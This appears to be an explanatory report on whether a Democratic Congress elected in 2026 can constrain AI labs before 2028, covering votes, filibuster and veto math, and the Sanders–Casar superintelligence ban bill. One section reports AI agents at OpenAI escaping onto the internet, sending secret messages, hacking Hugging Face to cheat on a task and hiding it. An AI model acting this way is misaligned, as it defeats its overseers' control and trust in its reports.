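# Can a Democratic Congress constrain AI labs before the 2028 US election?

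## The new Congress, its powers, and what it means to constrain an AI lab

Democrats won control of the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026, but Donald Trump, a Republican, remains president until January 2029. Some members of the new majority want to restrain AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI). Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI as the bill defines it. Others want the government to license, test or pause the most powerful models. Whether these efforts can change what the labs do before the presidential election on 7 November 2028 depends first on how many votes the Democrats have and how many more they need.

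More than half of respondents to an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That figure combines two different grievances, since it counts voters angry about a nearby data center together with those who fear losing control of the technology. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, saw no single Democratic mandate on AI in the results.

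### The seats

The Senate count settled first, on 17 November, when the Associated Press called the last outstanding race, in Alaska, for Mary Peltola. *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska* (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026) puts the Democratic caucus at 56 of 100 seats, nine of them gained from Republicans. The caucus, the group of senators who organize the chamber together, includes two independents, Sanders of Vermont and Angus King of Maine. Trump carried eight of the nine gained states in 2024, according to Inquisitr's *Mary Peltola beats Dan Sullivan as Democrats clinch 56-44 Senate majority* (2026), so an AI bill may not get all 56 votes. The political scientist Gregory Wawro warned in Greene's *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (2026) that the party's senators would not all vote the same way.

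The House count took a month. ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) gave the total as of 24 November. ABC News' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota US House district following recount* (2026) then reported that Johnson had won his southern Minnesota seat by 317 votes out of about 325,000, which brought the Democrats to 260. Two Louisiana seats go to runoffs on 12 December, so the party will finish with between 260 and 262 seats, its largest House majority since the one it won in 1990.

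### From bill to law

Any member may introduce a bill. It then goes to the committee that handles its subject, and most bills get no further, because the chair decides which ones get a hearing and a vote. Democrats will hold the chairs from January, but AI has no committee of its own, and the party has not agreed whether to create one. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special panel. Lau and colleagues noted a November report that several future committee chairs opposed such a panel, which would take subjects away from them. Senator Chris Van Hollen had favored a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the leadership contest of 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a side.

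House leaders can bring a bill to the floor in two main ways. They bring up most bills under "suspension of the rules", which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments, and requires two-thirds of those voting. For a contested bill, the Rules Committee proposes terms of debate, and a simple majority is enough to pass it. That means 218 votes if all 435 members vote, so Democrats can pass a bill without Republican votes even if as many as 42 Democrats vote against it.

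Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where a minority can hold up most bills by refusing to end debate, a practice called the filibuster. Mesa (2026) pointed out in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* that a senator no longer has to hold the floor and talk, because an objection is enough. Ending the delay requires a motion called cloture, which takes 60 votes. Senators cannot vote on the motion until two days after a colleague proposes it, according to a student guide from the office of Jeff Bingaman, a New Mexico senator until 2013, and up to 30 hours of further debate can follow. A minority can demand this process twice, first on whether to take up the bill and then on the bill itself, which can use up most of a week.

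Once both chambers have passed the same text, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it or return it with objections. If he does neither, the bill becomes law without his signature, unless Congress has adjourned and so prevented its return. In that case the bill dies, and Congress cannot override. After an ordinary veto, each chamber may vote again, and the bill becomes law if two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber agree, with a quorum present, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Veto Override Procedure in the House and Senate*.

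With every seat filled, every member voting and every Democrat in favor, the numbers come out as follows.

| Vote | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House passage | 218 of 435 | 260 | 0 |
| Senate cloture | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 |
| Senate passage | 51 of 100 | 56 | 0 |
| House override | 290 of 435 | 260 | 30 |
| Senate override | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 |

If Democrats win both Louisiana runoffs, the number of House Republicans needed to override a veto falls from 30 to 28. Every Democrat who defects adds one to the number of Republicans required. A bill that Trump is willing to sign needs votes from four Republican senators and no Republican representatives. Overriding a veto would take a quarter of Senate Republicans and about one in six House Republicans. Congress has rarely overridden any president's veto.

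Republican absences can help Democrats override a veto but not invoke cloture. Cloture takes three-fifths of all senators in office, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. An override takes two-thirds of those voting, or two yes votes for every no. If all 56 Democratic senators voted to override and no Republican joined them, they would win only if at least 16 of the 44 Republicans stayed away, leaving 28 to vote no. In the House, 260 Democrats could override against 130 opponents, which would require 45 Republicans to be absent if their party holds both Louisiana seats. Absences on that scale are not going to happen, but a few would slightly reduce the number of yes votes needed and let a Republican who will not vote against the president help less visibly.

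Democrats could remove the 60-vote hurdle themselves through the "nuclear option," in which a simple majority sets a new precedent for how the Senate applies its rules. Vice President JD Vance would break a tie against them, so they need 51 votes and can spare five. *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (Independent Voter News, 2026) lists at least four caucus members who publicly oppose abolishing the filibuster outright: John Fetterman, Jacky Rosen, Mark Warner and King. Narrower changes have more support. Schumer led an attempt to weaken it in 2022, but that failed when two Democrats sided with the Republicans. Mesa found him unwilling to commit either way since the midterms.

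Abolishing the filibuster would do less for AI legislation than the attention to it suggests, because Trump could still veto bills. It would help only bills that Trump would sign but fewer than four Republican senators would support, and there cannot be many of those. Budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending bills, already needs only 51 votes, but strict limits on its contents make it poorly suited to rules about which models a company may train, and the president can veto a reconciliation bill like any other. The more promising way around a reluctant president is to attach a measure to a bill that Congress can hardly let fail, such as the annual defense bill.

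Congress can use some of its powers without the president's signature. The Senate can reject the president's nominees. Either chamber can hold back a spending bill until it gets something in return, and committees can issue subpoenas, which compel witnesses to testify or hand over documents. None of this reverses executive policy by itself, as Franzen observed, and other subjects will compete with AI for the committees' time. On election night, House Democrats were planning investigations into the Trump family's business dealings, immigration enforcement and the Jeffrey Epstein scandal, among other things, according to CBS News' *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years* (2026).

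### The calendar

The outgoing Congress, in which Republicans control both chambers, lasts until 3 January 2027. Every bill still pending then lapses, including the Sanders–Casar bill, which its sponsors will have to reintroduce. House Democrats intend to start work the same day. Democratic Whip Katherine Clark's *Majority Leader-Elect Clark Releases 2027 House Calendar* (2026) promised action on living costs, health care and holding "the crooks accountable", but did not mention AI. Schumer's plan for his first hundred days, as Mesa described it, led with health care and tariffs. Neither list rules out an AI bill, but floor time is scarce and the leaders have already promised much of it to other issues.

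The new Congress opens 674 days, a little over 22 months, before the presidential election. Even after a law passes, it may take time to affect companies. Many statutes tell an agency to write detailed rules before companies have to comply, and a company may then challenge those rules in court. A bill that reached the president in the summer of 2028 might well change nothing at a lab by November.

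The next president takes office on 20 January 2029, 74 days after the election. Another new Congress convenes on 3 January 2029, and unfinished bills lapse again. If Democrats pass a bill in 2028 and lose it to a veto, they would therefore have to pass it again in the new Congress before a friendlier president could sign it.

### What the labs do, and some terms

A lab trains a model by running huge amounts of data through specialized chips in data centers, often for months. It then tests the model, uses it inside the company and, if all goes well, sells access to it or publishes it for others to download. A law can apply at any of these stages. If it applies only on release, a lab can still train a more powerful model and use it privately.

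Private use matters most to people who worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, with less and less human work. They fear that progress could become too fast for anyone to check, and much of this research would take place before any product reached the public. Recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree, since researchers have used software to build better software for decades. A legislator who wants to restrict it has to decide how much human work must disappear before the restriction applies, and how an inspector would measure that.

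Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human ability across most mental tasks. But on 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the terminology of AI with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Franzen noted that the order initially kept the existing legal definition of AI, and that it changed the government's vocabulary without establishing that any current system had surpassed human intelligence. A federal document about "SI" may therefore concern an ordinary chatbot. The ban bill also uses "superintelligence" more broadly than usual, so it could cover systems that do not exceed human ability across most mental tasks.

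### Four grades of constraint

Congress "constraining" a lab could mean anything from a criminal ban to an uncomfortable hearing. These constraints can be divided into four grades, ordered by how much choice they take away from the lab.

1. A prohibition. The law forbids a kind of system or activity outright, whatever precautions the lab takes.
2. A power to license or stop models. Under licensing, a lab may not train a model, or may not release it, until a government body approves. With a stop order, the government halts the training, use or release of a particular model. Officials decide case by case, and they may decide to allow everything.
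3. Duties to test and disclose. The lab must examine its models for dangerous abilities, or let outsiders do so, and must report what they find. It may still go ahead when the findings are bad.
4. A change of conduct without any law. The lab delays a release, drops a project or accepts outside inspection because of pressure, or because it expects a law and wants to get ahead of it.

The order is based on how much formal freedom each measure leaves the lab, which does not always match the measure's effect. A licensing office that approves every application constrains nobody, whereas a duty to publish test results might embarrass a company into shelving a model. A prohibition has little effect if officials choose not to enforce it.

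Getting a lab to change its conduct without passing a law is the easiest constraint to obtain, but the hardest to credit to Congress. In September 2026 AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Franzen described as resting on company-run safeguards, external audits and board oversight, with no regulator created by statute. If a signatory now hires an auditor, it may be because of the accord, its customers or its own engineers' worries. The new Congress deserves credit only if there is reason to think the lab would have acted differently without pressure from Congress. The lab can also reverse a voluntary change whenever it wants, unlike a duty written into law.

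### Four answers

There are four main views on whether Democrats can bring any of this about before the election. The most skeptical is that their bills are symbolic without the White House, since Trump can veto a law and would control the agencies that enforce it. A second is that Congress can pass a binding law in 2027, with enough Republican support to win Trump's signature or override his veto. A third is that Congress can press the labs without passing anything, through investigations, its control of federal spending and the threat of later legislation. The fourth is that the real limits will come from the White House and the states, where Democrats will hold 30 of the 50 governorships.

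## What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and released its text on 23 September. The Senate version is S. 5493, and the lead sponsor in the House is Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reported that progressives regard the ban as a top priority for Congress and for potential Democratic presidential candidates. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass in the outgoing Republican Congress, whose members had struggled to agree even on milder rules.

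The bill's three main provisions would permanently ban superintelligence, ban systems with certain traits that might lead to it, and pause work on the largest models until a new federal department has written rules for them.

### What counts as superintelligence

A system is superintelligent under the bill if it meets either of two tests, one about the breadth of its abilities and one about the danger it poses. The breadth test changed during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released with their announcement, proposed to cover systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill text requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. That is narrower, because equaling people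 is no longer enough and a broad range of tasks may be far fewer than most tasks.

A system meets the danger test if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. In the summary, disempowerment included undermining the US government. A system can meet this test without being better than people at most things, which is one reason the bill's definition is wider than the usual one.

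Some systems are hard to classify. A model that outperforms experts in mathematics, law and programming but does some ordinary office jobs badly would probably count as superintelligence under the early wording, since those fields already make a broad range. Under the later wording, officials would have to count the domains or tasks in which it beats people. Suppose they divide mental work into ten domains of ten tasks each, and a model beats people at six tasks in each of six domains and at none in the other four. It is then ahead in most domains but in only 36 of the 100 tasks. If a majority by either count is enough, the ban covers this model even though it is no better than people at the other 64 tasks. The result also depends on which people officials compare it with, because a model may draft a contract better than the average adult but worse than a good lawyer.

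The summary also covered any system that "can easily be modified" to reach the human level. Without this clause, a lab could train a superhuman model, add a filter that makes it refuse difficult questions, and claim that the model lacks the forbidden abilities. But how easily a model can be modified depends on who is modifying it. The lab can retrain its own model, while a customer who uses it over the internet may be able to change little more than the instructions. If the lab publishes the model for download, anyone with enough chips can retrain it, so the lab would have to predict what modifications strangers will manage to make. The lab might even be in breach because an outsider found a way to make an old model much more capable.

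A program that only designs viruses would not meet the breadth test. It would probably not meet the danger test either, because a person would still have to plan and carry out the attack. But it could help kill a great many people, and the sponsors need the bill's second prohibition to cover systems like it.

### The precursor traits

The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them name five:

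- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- giving "uplift", or substantial help, to someone designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The sponsors' announcement on 3 September also singled out systems that can subvert commands to shut down.

The ban on funding would apply to investors, and the ban on possession might apply to a hobbyist who has downloaded a model. The ban on deployment would cover use inside the company, so a lab could not keep a forbidden model for its own research.

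The virus-designing program would have the weapons trait. Its developer could argue that a program that only designs viruses will never lead to superintelligence and so does not fit the general definition. A court would have to decide whether having a listed trait is enough by itself.

### The pause and the new department

The pause would start immediately. Stan reported that it would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would reach that number in just under twelve days if they ran continuously. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, above the threshold, so the pause would almost certainly stop every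 leading lab's next large model.

Counting operations is simpler than measuring ability, and a lab can estimate the total before training begins. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A model just under the threshold in 2028 could be more capable than one well over it in 2026, and the pause would not apply to the newer model.

The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Leaving the department unstaffed would prolong the pause, at least on paper, so the labs would want the government to hire quickly. This is unusual, because a president who dislikes an ordinary regulation can leave the agency understaffed, and companies then have less to fear.

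The department would be at cabinet level, with a board of AI experts to advise it. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit their plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call. Sanders and Casar would also have the department monitor the most advanced systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

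The bill combines a prohibition with a licensing system. For most models, the licensing system would matter more in the long run, and its strictness would depend on rules that nobody has written yet.

### Penalties

The government would dissolve any company that broke the ban or the pause, or tried to get around them, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". A person who did so could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

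Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness in criminal law generally means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. This would matter a great deal at a lab, because engineers cannot be sure what a model can do until they have trained and tested it. An engineer might not want to build a model that can hack into computers, but know from the last model that the next one will probably be able to. Under a recklessness standard, training it anyway could be a crime. If the law punished only intentional violations, almost any lab could claim that the dangerous ability was a surprise.

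### Would it outlaw today's AI?

Reason's main complaint is that the bill would outlaw models people already use. The article cites the sponsors, who said when they introduced the bill that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of traits, and a model with any one of those traits would be banned.

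The article also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. People can argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers the capacity to "automate" research, without the qualifier "greatly".

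A defender of the bill could answer that automating the process of AI research means automating all of it, from choosing a question to training the finished model, so a model that only writes code for human researchers would be legal. The text allows that reading, although the sponsors' press release makes it harder to defend. The deception trait is more difficult to read narrowly. A chatbot that can bluff in a card game or play a con artist is capable of deceiving people, and nearly all chatbots can do this.

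Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. The pause does leave smaller models alone, but the complaint is about the precursor traits. The sponsors' summary suggests a better answer. It says that only superintelligence must be destroyed and that the department would supervise the removal of other dangerous capabilities, so the sponsors may have expected labs to repair their existing models and keep using them. But labs have no dependable way to remove a capability. Their methods often teach a model not to display it, and a little more training can bring it back.

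The sponsors could also accept the complaint. "Congress should immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control," Casar said in September, and he and Sanders think such systems already exist. On that view, taking some current models out of use is part of the bill's purpose. But that is a much bigger proposal than the title suggests, since most people understand superintelligence as something nobody has built yet. Reason has the stronger argument, because unless the sponsors narrow the list of traits, a prosecutor could use it against the labs' current products.

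### The case for a ban

The sponsors' main evidence that labs are losing control is an incident at OpenAI that became public in July. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes how more than 1,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) found a way onto the internet. They exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, including one that read "We should obey collective," and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

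Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that this happened during a safety exercise. The agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to an assignment. They tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged in messages to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions.

In these accounts the agents were cheating on a task and had no larger aim, so the incident is poor evidence that superintelligence is near but much better evidence that a lab can lose control of weaker systems without noticing. That risk helps explain why the bill bans traits such as hacking and deception without waiting for a system that outperforms people at most things. The same evidence would also support a milder law, such as one requiring outside monitoring and prompt reports of any escape.

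Sanders and Casar also argue that they are holding the labs to their own promises. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would stop scaling up its models, or hold back new ones, if its safeguards fell behind. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development in similar circumstances. The sponsors say none of the three has taken meaningful steps to act on these promises. A lab could reply that the conditions for stopping have not arisen. Under a voluntary promise, the lab decides whether they have, but the bill would give that decision to the government. Casar told reporters that commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry".

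Several lab employees endorsed the bill in a statement that Cappelletti obtained. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Their inside knowledge of the technology makes their fears worth taking seriously, but it is unclear from a handful of signatures how many of their colleagues agree.

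The bill has less support on the right. Steve Bannon, the former White House adviser, attended the same AI conference as Sanders in September, and Axios noted their shared opposition to data centers, but this does not mean that Bannon supports the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but called for "a more measured approach".

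Some supporters of strong regulation also think the bill goes too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, opposed a ban that was both permanent and unilateral. He supported a new AI agency, as he had before the Senate in 2023, and accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years.

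### China and the cost of stopping

A US law binds companies in the United States, and critics argue that if American labs stopped while Chinese labs carried on, Americans would lose the medicines, economic growth and military advantages that better AI might bring, and the world would get superintelligence anyway. Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Some Democrats share the concern. Sen. Mark Warner of Virginia called Sanders's earlier proposal for a moratorium on data centers "idiocy" and warned that it would only make China move faster.

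To meet this objection, the bill would make it US policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world through international agreements, coordination with allies, and measures such as export controls. The new department would work on this with the State Department. Export controls could slow Chinese labs if they cut off the labs' access to advanced chips, and the United States could then safely wait longer. But they could not stop China from training models with the chips it already has or can make. Congress also cannot negotiate a treaty itself.

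The Sanders–Casar bill would start the American pause immediately, even if China had not agreed to one. Sanders compares the problem to nuclear arms control. He told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan "was smart enough to understand that he had to sit down with Gorbachev" and work out a treaty. Bitter rivals can agree to limit dangerous technology, as that treaty shows, but it does not support stopping first. The United States began deploying new missiles in Europe in 1983 and gave them up under a 1987 treaty that required the Soviet Union to scrap its own. Inspectors could also count missiles, whereas a training run looks much like any other work in a data center.

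Others would put the agreement first. Rep. Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called in September for a deal with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Steinhauser had asked for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal earlier that month. But this approach lets each country keep racing while it waits for the other to sign.

Another reply is that the race is not worth winning. If nobody can control a superintelligent system, the country that builds it first gains nothing from it and may be its first victim. This is the sponsors' strongest argument, because it holds even if China never signs a treaty. But it only shows that the United States should not build an uncontrollable system itself, and Americans would still be exposed to a Chinese one. People who expect the labs to solve the control problem will also not accept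 the premise.

The drawbacks of stopping also differ between the parts of the bill. A ban on superintelligence alone would let companies sell every model short of it. Its drawbacks would come later, if there are diseases that only superintelligence could cure. The pause and the provisions on precursor traits would have greater immediate drawbacks. Trump also told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If he is right, the country could pause briefly and stay ahead. But the bill's pause has no fixed length, because it depends on how soon the government can staff a new department and finish its rules.

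### The data center bill and the "skinny" ban

Sanders had tried a different approach on 25 March, when he and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed a moratorium on new AI data centers, as Bloomberg Government reported in *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez* (2026). The Senate version, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214, 2026), would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. That legislation would also have to expressly end the moratorium, according to a condition quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

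The data center bill restricts what labs need to grow, while the September bill restricts the models themselves. An inspector can see a building site, so a construction moratorium would be easier to enforce than a ban on deceptive software. It would also appeal to voters who simply do not want a data center nearby. But labs could keep training models in their existing data centers, and could get more out of them by improving their methods. The moratorium would also be harder to lift, because ending it would take another act of Congress, whereas the pause in the September bill would end when the new department was ready.

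After the September bill, some Democrats turned to a narrower target. On 29 September, Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reported that Khanna was preparing a broad AI bill that included a temporary ban on "recursive AI". In early November, the day after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In a podcast interview released on 11 November, he called for a "skinny bill" on RSI. He said it would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might even attract Republicans.

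A bill like this could leave out the new department, the charters and the permanent ban on superintelligence, each of which gives somebody a reason to vote no. It would also address the activity many people in the field fear most. But when the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill. Reason noted that this bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it. The closest it comes to a definition is the trait about automating or greatly accelerating AI research.

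That trait would be a poor basis for a narrow bill because it is a capability. A model good enough at programming to speed up AI research is also useful to banks and hospitals, which would lose it under a ban. Casar could instead ban conduct, for example by forbidding labs to let AI systems design and train their successors unless people approve each step. Customers could then keep their products. But the banned work would happen on the labs' own computers, so the government would need inspectors inside the companies to know whether it had stopped.

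## The view that the bills are symbolic without the White House

Until January 2029, the Trump administration would choose any inspectors that a new law sent into the labs. Skeptics think every bill to restrain AI depends on the White House in the same way.

The full argument has five premises. The president can veto a bill he dislikes. Before a bill reaches him, 41 senators can block a final vote, and Republicans will have 44. If a bill becomes law anyway, an unwilling administration can decline to enforce it. Democrats do not agree on what to pass. Finally, sponsors gain from introducing a bill whether or not it passes, so introducing one is poor evidence that anyone expects it to become law.

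A bill has to get past the filibuster, the veto and the agencies in turn. If it had an even chance at each stage, and the stages were independent, it would have one chance in eight of changing anything. Its chance would be higher than that because the stages are linked. A bill that four Republican senators can support is more likely to be one that Trump would sign, and an administration that wanted a law has less reason to sabotage it.

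The argument therefore works best against the strongest bills. Enforcement of the ban bill is especially vulnerable. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that a new AI secretary would decide which systems count as "advanced" and could adjust the threshold over time. Trump would nominate that secretary, and an appointee who disliked the law might try to set the threshold so high that no lab reached it.

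### Who holds it

Since the midterms, several people have endorsed parts of this argument, but most draw a milder conclusion. *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026), published by Fox Business the day after the election, notes that Trump can still veto any federal legislation. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the same point but presents the veto as an opportunity for modest regulation. If Londono is right, only the stronger bills are symbolic.

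Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, warned that the new majority is neither filibuster-proof nor veto-proof, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). He was urging a backup plan, and still thought Democrats had the votes and the mandate to act.

Rep. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Kentucky Republican, comes closest to arguing that the bills are symbolic without the White House. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote, "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it." He wants a president and cabinet secretaries who will act instead. But he blames the industry's money for Congress's inaction, and that money would still be there under a president who favored regulation.

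Other pessimistic forecasts date from before the election, when Republicans ran both chambers. In September, Basu called consensus on federal AI regulation "almost unimaginable this year" in *Washington's AI paralysis* (2026). CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) that House Democrats could do little more than ask Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards. Democrats could not schedule a vote in that Congress, so these judgments are weak evidence about the next one.

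Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, made an October forecast that holds up better after the election. They expected no AI bill to pass in 2026, and said that even a Democratic Congress would need some Republican votes to pass one. A bill still needs Republican votes in the Senate. But the size of the Democratic victory made Hashim much more hopeful. On 4 November, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), he predicted that a strong bill would pass in the first months of 2027 and thought Trump might sign it.

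### Where Democrats disagree

Progressive Democrats want the fastest and strictest action. Rep. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wrote after the election that a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence should top the party's agenda "on day one". According to Wilkins, Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is pushing the ban bill with Casar and Sanders, but Wilkins thought it unclear whether moderates would support it.

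Some moderates already sound unwilling. Rep. Scott Peters of California told Politico that the discussion of AI so far was "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact" (quoted in Bracy, 2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*). *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, an op-ed on the House website of Sam Liccardo, another California Democrat, rejected Sanders's call for a moratorium on data centers. It said, "No amount of regulation will stop AI development," and argued that slowing down would let China write the rules. Peters and Liccardo could both vote no without endangering a bill in the House, where Democrats can spare 42 votes, but senators with the same views would matter much more.

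The most damaging dispute is over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In June, Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft of what became the FRONTIER Act, which would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. The House Democrats' own commission on AI, led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, rejected the draft the same day, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the draft's preemption, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

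Lieu agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent, but said "you have to build a consensus" first. He promised to give Jeffries a framework by the end of the year. According to Hashim and Irwin, party leaders also complained that Trahan had bypassed them.

The likely committee chairs have their own plans. Sen. Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is in line to lead the Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that calls for the government and independent experts to exercise "constant oversight" of the most powerful models. It does not mention preemption, and Adam Thierer, an analyst who favors light regulation, replied that no compromise was possible unless she got serious about it. Rep. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, who expects to lead the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has promised a "bold agenda" to "rein in Big Tech". AI labs are only part of it. Bracy noted that Pallone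 is also looking into companies that charge different customers different prices.

Preemption complicates the search for 60 Senate votes because it gains Republican support but loses some Democrats. If adding it to a bill with 56 votes won six Republicans and lost three Democrats, the bill would have 59 votes and fail to overcome a filibuster.

Democratic leaders have also had reason to be wary of the industry's campaign spending. Strategists advised Democratic candidates not to antagonize a pro-AI group with more than $300 million to spend, according to a Financial Times report that Futurism (2026) summarized. The election results have weakened the case for that advice. Hashim pointed out that Leading the Future, an industry-backed political action committee, lost the only competitive race it entered on election night, while committees that favor AI safety had major wins. Democrats now have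 less to fear from the industry, but that does not settle which bill they should support.

### Why sponsor a bill that may fail

Political scientists have long doubted that members of Congress introduce bills only to pass them. In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), David Mayhew asked how members would behave if they cared only about re-election. He found that they would gain from advertising themselves, claiming credit for benefits, and taking positions. A member can take a position through a speech, a vote or a bill. Voters reward the statement itself, and if nothing comes of it, one legislator among 535 can plausibly blame the others. So a member has much more reason to introduce a popular bill than to do the slow work of passing it.

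Frances Lee extended this reasoning to whole parties in *Insecure Majorities* (2016). She argued that since 1980 each party has usually had a realistic hope of winning control of Congress at the next election, so each gains more by sharpening its differences with the other than by helping it govern. A messaging bill suits this purpose if the other party votes against it. A bill that half the Republicans voted for would be less useful in a campaign, though it would make a better law.

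A law that Trump signed would give him part of the credit, so some Democrats might prefer to leave the dispute over AI unresolved for the 2028 campaign. The Bulwark's *Dems to America* reported that, before the midterms, Sen. Chris Murphy was among those who thought that finding a clear message on AI and technology was one of the party's most important tasks. When Sanders released the ban bill, he told Wu, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now." Axios judged that even if the effort failed, it showed that Sanders saw an audience for more aggressive policy.

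Yet the theory does not fit the sponsors very well. Sanders is 85 and not up for reelection until 2030, so he has little need to advertise his positions. Casar thinks his "skinny bill" might attract Republicans, which would make it less useful as a messaging bill. Mixed motives are also normal, and plenty of bills that members used to take positions became law. How the sponsors respond when someone offers them part of what they asked for will be a better test of their intentions.

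### The freeze, the clones and the platforms

The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s is the closest match to the present. It called for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In August 1982 the House voted 204 to 202 to replace a freeze resolution with one that backed President Reagan's arms policy. Democrats then gained 26 House seats in the midterms, and voters in eight states approved freeze measures on the same day. On 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. The Republican-controlled Senate rejected the freeze in October.

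House members gave up very little by voting for the freeze, which makes the vote a strong example of what Mayhew called position-taking. The resolution was a request that Reagan negotiate, and he could have ignored it. Within three weeks the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile, so at least 80 members must have voted for both the freeze and the missile.

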